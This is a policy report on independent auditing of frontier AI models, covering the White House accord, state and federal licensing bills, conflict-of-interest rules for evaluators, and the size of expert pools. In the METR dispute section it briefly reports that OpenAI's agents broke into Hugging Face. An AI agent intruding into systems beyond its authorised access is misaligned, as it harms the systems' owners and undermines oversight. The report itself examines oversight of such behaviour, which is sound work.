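Outsiders can also join work that is already under way. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process in which a developer's own staff typically assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards are good enough. Outside assessors can contribute to either stage. For developers, this is cheaper than running a parallel process, and safer because fewer people see their secrets.

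The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports private evaluation under federal licences, adds that specialists in the AI industry have more expertise and capacity than the government, and that competition gives them a reason to use both well. Competition for a regulator's approval will probably make firms careful, but firms that want a developer's next contract may prefer to please the developer.

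### The White House accord

The federal government has so far chosen this route. In September 2026 SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that it contained four commitments and no dates. The companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed to a timetable:

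- By 31 December 2026, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each will aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The timetable supports the argument about speed. The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor, whereas the National AI Laboratory would need about 18 months to open. But the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could sign a contract on December 31 and receive no report for a year without breaking its pledge.

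Each company also does its own hiring. Six of the world's richest companies are looking for auditors in the same month, and qualified evaluators are few, so the auditors may all run short of specialists at the same time. Which specialists they need will depend on the controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, quotes the White House on keeping models from entering "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That is work for security researchers, and if the auditors' contracts cover nothing else, the auditors might not consult virologists at all.

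### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to place outside evaluators inside their companies. Evaluators who work on site with access to internal systems can look at records that a visitor wouldn't know to ask for. They can also watch how staff make decisions, which they couldn't learn from testing the finished model.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to ensure that evaluators' access to AI developers produces useful results. Much depends on the evaluator's expertise. METR's tester at Anthropic was studying how the company monitors its AI agents, which a good AI researcher can do. Judging the company's toxicology tests would take a toxicologist, though perhaps only for a week. Few evaluation organizations could afford to keep a toxicologist inside every developer all year.

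California may legally require placements that are now voluntary. The Assure Act, a state bill, would put outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

If many companies need on-site auditors, large consulting firms will look attractive because they can supply staff quickly and already know how to handle confidential work. But they also sell many other services. In December 2025, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture employees to use Claude, so Accenture gains when its clients adopt Claude. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions exclude firms that do other significant business with the developer, which would rule out Accenture as an evaluator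 of Anthropic's models. The accord's published timetable has no similar exclusion.

### Licensing private evaluators

Several legislatures have tried a middle course, in which private firms do the evaluations and the government sets standards for them. They have reason to act because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

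The measures vary a good deal on whether a developer must take part. They vary less on who picks the evaluator.

| Measure | Status | Compulsory? | Who chooses the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from 2028 | Yes, for large frontier developers | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Law, with criteria due by January 2028 | No | The developer, if it wants one |
| Connecticut pilot | Law, July 2027 to June 2030 | No | The developer, from at most five approved IVOs |
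| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Yes, above set sizes | The developer chooses its compliance auditor; a separate assessment requires a federally licensed IVO |
| Great American AI Act | Federal draft | Yes, for large frontier developers | The developer, from IVOs that CAISI licenses |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Federal bill | Yes, above a computing threshold | The Department of Energy runs the testing programme |

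Illinois has the strictest law in force, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computer operations. From January 2028, each developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has followed the Act's rules on its safety framework, the document that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result.

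The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The auditor's report must list the people involved, any conflicts of interest and the methods used. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois law the first in the United States to require yearly independent compliance audits of such companies.

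An auditor can check compliance without testing the model itself. If a developer's framework promises a biological risk test before every release, the auditor can confirm that the test took place, who ran it and what management did with the result. Judging whether the test's questions were good takes a virologist, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to have one. It requires experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise "in the safety of frontier models", which hiring an AI engineer could satisfy.

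California's law doesn't require anyone to be audited. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay IVOs at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings.

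The main incentive for developers is that a court may treat an audit as relevant, though not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. An accompanying law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors, and nobody outside the register may offer or conduct an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. This rule would probably not apply to a pool that only lent experts to registered auditors, but it might apply to one that offered to run audits.

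BSA, a software industry group, still considers a state framework for IVOs premature, even after amendments in August removed a planned AI standards commission. The objection has some merit, because the state will choose auditors before anyone has agreed how to audit. But working groups under the law will discuss auditing standards, and agreement could take years.

Connecticut's pilot lets each applicant propose what it will verify. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), an applicant must name the risks it will check, define an acceptable level for each, explain how it will measure them, and give its staff's qualifications. The state will approve no more than five organisations. The organisation that verified a model must reassess it if the developer makes a material change, for example to its training data or intended use.

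Verification can serve as evidence in private lawsuits over injury or property damage, but only for the specific risk the organisation checked. It has no effect on cases the state brings, and a developer loses the benefit if it misled the verifier or ignored required corrections. The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, including how much of the industry took part.

The federal bills go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether their framework and safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

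An IVO would need domain experts to answer that question. To get a licence, it would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods, its proposed subcontractors and the qualifications of everyone who would carry out assessments. The Commerce Department would set up procedures for expert panels on specific catastrophic risks. These panels would advise on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons would in effect be a small expert pool, though its members would judge the evaluators rather than the models.

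The Great American AI Act would put CAISI in charge of licensing IVOs. Large developers would have to hire a licensed IVO, which would report to CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The act would also override state AI laws for three years, so an evaluator that had prepared for Illinois's rules could find that they no longer applied.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is closer to a permanent team than to a shared pool. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would require government testing through the Department of Energy before the most powerful models go on sale. The department's national laboratories and staff with security clearances would help with nuclear and biological risks, but less with medical advice or contract law.

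### What the licence leaves unsettled

Licensing can give evaluators a reason to report problems in writing, even at the risk of losing a client. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored.

Licensing needs back-checks of auditors' work, like those in the Gujarat experiment. The threat of losing a licence did not keep auditors there honest. An AI catastrophe may never happen, or may happen years after the audit, so a regulator that waits for one will seldom catch a lenient IVO.

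The bans on financial interests also leave gaps. Hatheway reports that METR receives computing credits from the developers it works with. Illinois's definitions don't make clear whether free computing or the hope of another contract counts as a financial interest. The Act allows a developer to pay the same auditor repeatedly. A rule about companies' finances also only partly covers the personal ties of the people who do the work.

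The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is very hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor wants to measure. A licensed evaluator can therefore be honest and independent but still reach the wrong conclusion. In a companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the same organisation adds that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Under California's and Connecticut's rules on evidence, for example, a weak audit might help a developer in court.

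### Where a pool would compete and where it would help

A pool would compete with permanent teams for money and people. Congress might see little reason to fund a separate pool if it already gave CAISI $100 million a year. A biologist who took a full-time post at a National AI Laboratory would no longer be available to other evaluators, and she might do more good there than she would working for a pool twice a year.

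The conflict with developers would be over control of the choice of evaluator, which the laws in Illinois, California and Connecticut leave to the developer. A pool could start under these laws if it supplied individual experts to whichever evaluator the developer chose. If it insisted on assigning whole evaluation teams, the laws would have to change, much as they would for a common fund.

The legal texts allow evaluators to use outside experts. Illinois accepts an auditor that contracts with experts instead of employing them, and California's criteria allow an IVO to employ or "otherwise engage" its specialists. The FRONTIER Act would let an applicant list subcontractors. None of these measures requires each evaluator to employ its own virologist, and in Connecticut it would be wasteful for five organisations to recruit one each for what may be a handful of assessments.

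The pool's operator could vet and pay the experts itself, as a common fund could, and bill the evaluator. A new risk is that an expert who helped rival evaluators might see several developers' secrets within a few months. Confidentiality agreements would have to cover this, and the operator might need to make experts wait before working on a competing model.

CAISI and the British institute could instead have their permanent staff design the tests, keep the unpublished questions and deal with the developers, and call in outside specialists from the pool for baselines, grading and second opinions. Those specialists would learn less about each developer than a full-time employee does, but they wouldn't need to know much for a few hours of grading.

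The first demand for experts may well come from the auditors that the six companies are hiring this month. These auditors will have contracts and access before they have experts such as toxicologists, and no public pool is ready to supply them. They will probably find experts the way evaluators do now, or ask the developer for recommendations.

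## How strictly to exclude experts with ties to developers

If an auditor asks a developer to recommend a toxicologist, the developer will probably suggest someone who has worked for it before. She may be excellent and honest, but whoever runs an expert pool has to decide whether to let her evaluate that developer's next model. Supporters of independent evaluation disagree about this.

### Eliminating conflicts or balancing them

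The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued for strict exclusion in a letter to the European Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024). Article 68 of the AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, requires the AI Office to "actively manage and prevent" conflicts of interest on the EU's Scientific Panel. The ICCL quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who wrote that a conflict of interest "cannot be managed. It must be eliminated." The ICCL argued that managing conflicts would be impossible because AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to gain indirect influence over regulators.

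The ICCL also argued that developers could overturn the Commission's decisions in court if the panel did not look impartial. Its letter cites a March 2024 case in which the EU's highest court annulled the refusal of a medicine for alcohol dependence because experts who had advised on it had industry ties, including work on a rival product. Similarly, an AI expert with ties to OpenAI might have a reason to be hard on Anthropic.

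The letter is less convincing on whether there are enough neutral experts. It quotes a US official who found truly neutral academic experts increasingly rare, yet it predicts that the Commission will have no difficulty filling the panel because European governments fund so many good academics. Its fallback of putting conflicted experts on the Advisory Forum is sensible. The Commission could still hear their views, but they would not vote on a warning about a model or read a developer's confidential documents.

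Zenner took the opposite view a year later, though not in reply to the ICCL. He pointed out that many of the best AI researchers have had research grants, red-teaming contracts or policy work from industry. He considered this acceptable if the panel also had "a decent number" of members without such ties and was impartial as a group.

Zenner's argument works well for votes. A warning needs the support of 31 members, so a handful of people with ties to one developer couldn't block or carry it alone. The argument works less well for the panel's daily business, which is handled by teams of a rapporteur and two contributors. If 20 of the 60 members had ties and the Commission drew names at random, about a quarter of these teams would have at least two members with ties. The Commission does consider conflicts when it appoints a team, but it has to do so every time, because most of a team could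 have ties even if most of the panel doesn't.

### Three sets of rules

The European Commission's regulation bars members, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. These are the only ties it bans outright. Members must declare any others, and the AI Office can dismiss a member who doesn't.

The European Commission's declaration form asks about jobs and consulting, seats on boards and advisory bodies, research support, investments, intellectual property, public positions and the interests of close family. A final question covers anything else that could seem to undermine the applicant's independence. Questions about past activities go back five years. Answering "yes" does not automatically disqualify an applicant. If the Commission decides the tie is a conflict, it can reject the applicant or appoint her with restrictions,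 such as keeping her out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published its own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an outside evaluation independent. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts, including financial dependence, but critics think it leaves too much out. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) lists the ties that the standard misses or treats too lightly.

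*Frontier AI Auditing* sets stricter rules for the lead auditor of a developer than for the rest of the audit team. At least six of its authors now sit on the EU panel.

| Tie | EU panel | AEF-1, with the gaps Bak-Coleman found | *Frontier AI Auditing* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current job | Banned | Checks current employment | Auditors must be independent third parties |
| Contracts | Current ones banned if they could affect independence; past ones declared | Misses past consulting | Firms must keep auditing separate from consulting |
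| Shares | Declared above €10,000, or from 5% of votes | Has rules on financial independence | Lead auditor may hold none directly; others disclose them |
| Research grants | Declared for five years | Requires disclosure of financial dependence | Disclosure of financial ties |
| Family | Declared for spouse, children and parents | Too lenient | No specific rule |
| Past jobs | Declared for five years | Misses recent employment | Cooling-off period, or a narrow role |
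| Expected jobs | Upcoming activities declared | Misses pending offers | Cooling-off period |
| Beliefs and friends | Some public positions declared | Too lenient on friends and colleagues | A larger and more varied supply of auditors |

### Jobs, contracts, shares and grants

Excluding a developer's current employees from independent evaluations of its model is uncontroversial. Contracts are harder to assess because money from developers often reaches domain experts indirectly. A physician who writes questions for an expert-hiring company such as Mercor has a contract with Mercor, even if a developer is buying the questions. The EU's ban might not apply to her, but she would probably have to declare the work because the declaration form covers professional relationships with any company that has an interest in the field.

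The ban can also exclude people who pose little risk. It covers ties to providers of any AI system, so it could rule out a radiologist who advises a small firm that sells software for reading scans, even though the firm may have nothing to gain from a test of OpenAI's models. The Commission could still admit her if it decided that her contract with the firm did not affect her independence.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed on 16 November 2026 with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo's co-founder Marius Hobbhahn is also on the EU panel. The agreement is with Apollo, not with him personally, so it is unclear whether the ban applies. If it doesn't, he should at least declare the agreement and stand aside from the panel's work on OpenAI.

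This is now a practical matter, because panel members helped write the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic this autumn. The European Commission's account does not name those members or mention any recusals. They may have done some of that work before the Apollo agreement. Still, publishing the names of those who stood aside would do the Commission no harm and would show that its rules work.

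Owning shares in a developer creates a direct financial interest, but the rules on it are mild. A former employee with €1 million of a developer's stock would have to declare it to the Commission, but no rule would automatically keep her off the panel. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that she could not lead an audit of that company but could work on one if she disclosed the stock. Its reasoning is that many experts on frontier AI hold such equity, and excluding all of them could leave too few qualified auditors. Former employees also can't easily sell shares in a company that is still private.

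Almost anyone with a pension fund owns a little of Google or Microsoft through a stock index. *Frontier AI Auditing* would treat these indirect holdings more leniently but leaves the exact rules for later. The EU's €10,000 threshold is a reasonable way to ignore trivial investments, but it is less suitable for someone with €9,000 in a single start-up whose value could multiply after a successful model release.

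Research grants are probably the most common tie among academics, and they worried the ICCL most. The EU form covers support for the expert's research institution as well as for the expert. A virologist might therefore have to declare a Google grant to computer scientists at her institute whom she has never met. Excluding her because of that grant would be absurd, but requiring her to declare it does little harm. A grant that pays her own salary and comes up for renewal next year deserves much more attention.

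Members on the European Commission's list have several kinds of ties to developers. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both worked at OpenAI within the five years that the form covers. Adam Gleave, like Hobbhahn, comes from an organisation that tests developers' models. For the academics on the panel, the most likely tie to industry is research support. In practice, the Commission has followed Zenner's approach rather than the ICCL's.

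### Family, former jobs and future jobs

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps in AEF-1 with a hypothetical example. A brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation that their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, plus as much equity as he gave up.

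The EU form would require the brother to declare most of these ties. He would have to declare his father's investment, because a father counts as close family. He would also have to declare the charity's support and, if he accepted the job, his upcoming change of employer. But the form's definition of close family leaves out siblings, so only the final catch-all question would cover his sister's shares. The definition also leaves out an unmarried partner who isn't in a registered partnership with the expert. A pool could fix both problems by asking about siblings and anyone who shares the expert's home.

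Former employees bring useful knowledge, such as which internal tests a developer's staff take seriously, but they may also be loyal to the developer or hold a grudge against it. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a cooling-off period before they audit their old employer. If that would exclude too many people, the paper would let recent employees work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task. It acknowledges that a lead auditor could then be in charge in name only, while a subcontractor does all the real work. One safeguard is to require lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing.

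In June 2026 Transparency International EU and three other groups asked the Commission to revoke the appointment of its AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. He had suspended his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai, but the groups still considered them an ethics problem (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026, *TI EU and civil society groups call on Commission*). The objection is fair, because someone who suspends a seat instead of resigning may expect to return to it.

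The prospect of a future job is the hardest financial tie to regulate. An expert can declare a job offer, but one who only hopes to work at Anthropic one day has nothing to declare, and may not even admit the hope to herself. The temptation to please a possible employer is probably greater for a young AI researcher than for a tenured professor of toxicology, who is less likely to want to leave her field.

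### Friends, funders and shared beliefs

Some critics think rules about individuals miss the larger problem that the evaluators are all closely connected. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum share funders, board members and former employers, and grew with funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible and includes many people who regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. For example, the head of one forum member, Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and ran the AI programme of a philanthropic organisation.

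Evaluators' funders can also have a stake in AI developers. METR has received donations on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is the Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn. Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose such stakes. Ahmed (2026) similarly reported, in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, that the United Nations' AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

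The EU panel also draws heavily on a few networks. According to the University of Cambridge, five of the 60 panellists are current or former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts ten of its members on the panel. These numbers are weak evidence of a shared outlook, because ELLIS members work on many subjects and a small field will always have a few centres where many people have studied or worked.

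A shared outlook could make an evaluation too harsh or too lenient. People who fear an AI catastrophe may read too much into an ambiguous test result. They may also trust a developer whose staff share their fears, or spend so much time on catastrophic risks that they overlook a chatbot's bad medical advice.

Excluding experts for their beliefs would still be a mistake. People who worry about dangerous AI were among the first to learn how to test for it. Somebody would also have to decide which opinions counted as neutral, and a government that wanted a lenient evaluation could define almost any critic as biased. The EU form handles this reasonably well. Applicants must say on it whether they have held a position in which they defended an opinion on AI. A former lobbyist for a developer and a former campaigner for stricter laws would both have to answer "yes", but that alone would not disqualify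 either of them.

### The METR dispute

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that in September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives thought evaluators such as METR were too close to the leading AI companies. METR had helped to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, and an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

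METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from the leading developers are well suited to evaluating models.

METR's published policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies but accepts large amounts of free model use from developers. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes a METR disclosure that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that METR shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges praises METR's candour but thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself. For instance, an accountant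 who had dated or lived with the people she was auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

METR's reply about timing is relevant because, if Christiano was not on the board during the investigation, his wife had no tie to a current board member to declare. But people usually discuss a board seat before they take it, and METR's reply, as Curi reports it, does not cover when those discussions began. None of this shows that the investigation was lenient, but under the EU's rules the investigator would have to declare the seat now, and it would be a good reason to keep her off later work on OpenAI.

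Refusing a developer's money doesn't remove ties through marriage, friendship or a shared office. METR could move its office and keep people with close personal ties off particular investigations. It can't do much about staff who made friends at a developer years ago, except choose the team carefully and tell readers about the ties that remain.

Replacing METR with an ordinary contractor would bring other ties. Curi mentions the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen as one of many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients. Booz Allen's staff may have fewer friends at OpenAI, but because the company sells technology services, it could have more business interests in AI. The dispute did not deter OpenAI, which signed up METR and three other assessors two months later.

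### How quickly strict rules shrink a field

An invented example shows what is at stake. Imagine 200 specialists who can judge whether a model would help someone make a dangerous virus. For simplicity, each has at most one kind of tie to developers. The pool's operator applies one rule after another:

| The pool excludes | Experts removed | Experts left |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 200 |
| Developers' current employees and contractors | 40 | 160 |
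| Anyone who worked for a developer in the past five years | 40 | 120 |
| Owners of developers' shares | 12 | 108 |
| Anyone whose research a developer supported in the past five years | 36 | 72 |
| Close family of developers' staff | 4 | 68 |
| Anyone who hopes to work for a developer | 16 | 52 |
| Anyone with close friends at a developer, or a funder that has invested in one | 18 | 34 |

Together, the rules remove 83% of the field, though each sounds reasonable on its own. If one specialist in ten knows the family of viruses in a test, the pool has about three suitable people left, and some of them may be unavailable.

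Recusal would keep many more experts available. Suppose the operator excludes only current staff, contractors and shareholders, which leaves 148 people. Of these, 96 are tied to one of four developers, 24 to each, through a past job, a grant, a relative or the hope of a job. When a developer's model is evaluated, the 24 people tied to that developer stand aside and the other 124 can take part, including about 12 who know the relevant viruses. The 18 with friends or funders in the industry disclose those ties and stay.

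Research funding shows what can go wrong when an operator runs out of suitable people. Müller (2026), in *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge*, draws on almost four decades as an applicant, coordinator and reviewer of research grants. In specialised fields, he writes, many of the best-qualified reviewers have worked with likely applicants. Strict conflict rules therefore lead funding panels to use reviewers from more distant fields, who rely on surface signs of quality such as polished writing and prestigious partners.

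Müller offers one insider's observations, not data, and he also blames low pay and a lack of career recognition for the shortage of reviewers. But the mechanism is plausible, and it could do more damage in AI evaluation because language models are very good at polished writing. A plant biologist might be impressed by a fluent laboratory protocol that a virologist would recognise as useless, or might miss the one correct detail that makes a protocol dangerous.

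The proportions in a real field could be quite different. Most virologists and lawyers have probably never worked for an AI developer. People who know how to get past a model's safeguards are much more likely to have worked for one. A pool of domain experts can therefore have stricter rules than a panel of AI researchers and still find enough members. A strict rule may exclude fewer virologists than the EU's experience with AI researchers suggests. This difference may narrow as developers hire virologists for red-teaming, since each one hired acquires a tie.

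### Matching the remedy to the tie

**Disclosure** suits ties that are common and fairly weak, such as a grant to another department or a small holding through an index fund. It lets readers decide how much weight to give a judgment, but the expert still has the same reason to be lenient. It also needs to be specific, because a statement that "some staff" have friends at AI companies doesn't show whether the person who wrote the conclusions does. To protect privacy, experts could give the details to the pool's operator, which would publish only the kind of tie and the developer's name.

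Recusal works for ties to a single developer, such as a spouse's job or a recent contract. It is less effective for shares, because an expert with a large stake in OpenAI who stood aside only from OpenAI's tests could still profit if a harsh report delayed Anthropic's next model. It is simpler to exclude people with substantial direct shareholdings from all tests of frontier models until they sell. Recusal also can't deal with a shared outlook, because there may be nobody without that outlook to take over.

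**Cooling-off periods** can apply to experts' past and future jobs with developers. Five years is too long for AI researchers, because someone who left a developer in December 2021 left before ChatGPT existed and may know little about how the company works now. US law makes an accounting firm wait one year before auditing a company whose new finance chief came from the firm's audit team. A similar period seems a reasonable start for people who lead evaluations. The pool could also ask them not to join a developer for a year after judging its model. That wouldn't affect most virologists, but it could deter the young AI researchers whom evaluators most need.

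Mixed teams are the best remedy for shared beliefs, and they apply Zenner's idea where it matters most. At least one person on each team should come from outside the usual circle. For a biological test, this might be a public-health scientist with no background in AI safety. The outsider should have the right to publish a dissent and should see the same evidence as the others, since someone who reads only the final draft would add very little.

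A pool can sometimes avoid the problem by hiding the developer's name. If experts are grading written answers, the evaluator can mix answers from several companies' models and remove anything that identifies their source. Graders then can't easily favour a developer they have ties to. Some might recognise a model's style, and the method wouldn't work for experts inside a developer's offices, but it costs little and suits much of the work that domain experts do.

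Public reputation gives experts a reason to resist pressure if outsiders can eventually find out who was right. Signed reports help because they make it harder for a lenient lead auditor to hide behind the organisation. Reputation is a weaker safeguard when the evidence stays confidential. Its effect also depends on whose opinion the expert cares about. If most of her peers work for developers, wanting a reputation for being reasonable may make her lenient.

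The rules should be strictest for those who lead an evaluation, write its conclusions or choose the other experts, because they have the most influence. They should have no recent job with the developer, no shares in any frontier developer and no close relative on its staff or board. A chemist who grades fifty unlabelled answers can safely have more ties, as long as she declares them and a second grader checks a sample of her work.

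## How many experts a pool needs and whether they would be available

A pool needs enough experts who are eligible under conflict-of-interest rules and free to work while the model is open for testing.

### A formula for the size of a pool

An operator can estimate how many members it needs by adding up the expert hours its users will want in a year and dividing by the hours one member can give:

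**Members = (evaluations a year × fields per evaluation × experts per field × hours per expert) ÷ hours per member per year**

Suppose a pool evaluates every model from six developers, the number that signed the White House accord, and each developer releases a model every two months, the average that Kalkar and colleagues cite for leading developers. The pool would then support 36 evaluations a year. If each evaluation covers four fields, such as virology, chemistry, medicine and law, and needs 15 hours from each of ten experts per field, the experts would work 36 × 4 × 10 × 15 = 21,600 hours a year. If each member can give 60 hours a year, or seven and a half working days, the pool needs 360 members.

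Hours are not the only limit. A single evaluation in this example needs 40 different people, however many hours each of them can give.

The example assumes 150 hours of expert time per field (ten experts for 15 hours each), which falls within the range of three published tests. The ABC-Bench baseline took 175 hours, and the specialists who verified research reports for DeepFact worked for more than 400 hours. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research by comparing their judgments with those of human researchers. Ten researchers assessed 45 sets of proposals, with four people on each set. The paper reports that each person spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion on every five sets, which comes to 90 hours in all.

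| Basis for the estimate | Expert hours per field | Total hours a year | Members needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | 90 | 12,960 | 216 |
| The example above | 150 | 21,600 | 360 |
| ABC-Bench | 175 | 25,200 | 420 |
| DeepFact | 400 or more | 57,600 or more | 960 or more |

These projects had very different purposes, so the range is only a rough guide. Doubling the number of evaluations has the same effect on the pool's size as doubling the hours per expert or halving the time each member gives. The amount of new expert work in each evaluation therefore matters most, because it has the widest plausible range. The formula assumes that experts start again with every model, but one ABC-Bench baseline served for eight models. If experts can reuse most of their work, the pool can be much smaller.

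Counting experts by field can also hide shortages, because a pool that lists ten physicists is unlikely to have ten experts on turbulent flow. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics from 32 contributors. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and even a specialist might struggle with the full set in her own broad area.

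### The United Nations roster

The United Nations has kept a large roster of specialists for rare and urgent work since the late 1980s. In 1987, after reports of chemical attacks in the Iran–Iraq War, the General Assembly set up a mechanism to investigate alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. Governments nominate the experts, and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) maintains the roster. In July 2026 it had 649 "qualified experts" who could join a mission, 139 consultants who advise the secretary-general, and 102 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026).

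Many of these people might not answer a call. In January 2025 UNODA reported that only 56% of its qualified experts were in communication with it. To count, an expert needed only to have replied to one exercise or attended one event since December 2021. At the same response rate, an AI evaluation pool would need about 640 names to get 360 working members, which is close to the size of the UN roster.

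To keep the list usable, UNODA contacts the experts and laboratories every year to see who replies and who is available. Governments can ask UNODA how their own nominees did. In April 2026 it asked everyone to update their qualifications and contact details, and 126 people attended its online introductions in June.

Training reaches far fewer people. The three courses that UNODA held between May and July 2026 took 11, 15 and 16 experts. Experts must complete a field-safety course before going on a mission, and UNODA has been running that course about twice a year for 11 to 20 people at a time. At that rate, training all 649 experts would take at least 16 years. The certificate for shipping infectious samples expires after two years, and in October 2025 UNODA held its first refresher course, mainly for people whose basic training was more than five years old. Donors pay for these courses,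 and UNODA warned in January 2026 that their funding had become less predictable.

An AI evaluation pool would have an easier job training its experts, because a toxicologist can learn to use a grading rubric online in hours. But it would face the same choice between training everyone a little and training a small group well.

The UN has activated the Secretary-General's Mechanism for investigating alleged chemical and biological weapons use only three times, in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, always over chemical weapons. Brackmann, Blasse and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use*, describe a rehearsal for a biological case. In September 2022, 19 experts from 16 countries spent ten days in Berlin investigating a fictional outbreak of drug-resistant plague among refugees. They negotiated with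 officials, interviewed witnesses, took samples and presented their findings while actors and organisers simulated media pressure.

Brackmann and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is ready for a real investigation, although the team needed better planning, more familiarity with its equipment and stronger interviewing skills. UNODA and its partners have since added courses on sampling and interviewing. The conclusion deserves some caution because it comes from people who organised or evaluated the exercise. In a real investigation, a team is supposed to leave within 48 hours of the secretary-general's decision. UNODA picked the 19 participants for a planned event, so the exercise provides little evidence about whether 19 suitable people could leave at such short notice.

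### Two hundred military clinicians

The US Defense Department gathered a much larger group for a test of medical AI, mainly because the experts already worked in its health system. More than 200 clinicians, healthcare analysts and others took part in autumn 2024, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). They compared how well three popular language models summarised clinical notes and answered medical questions as chatbots. The non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the red-teaming, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

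The participants produced more than 800 findings of possible biases and vulnerabilities, or about four each. The agency did not say how many were serious or how many were duplicates. Still, the work should have some lasting value, because the department planned to turn the findings into datasets for testing later models (Fox, in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*).

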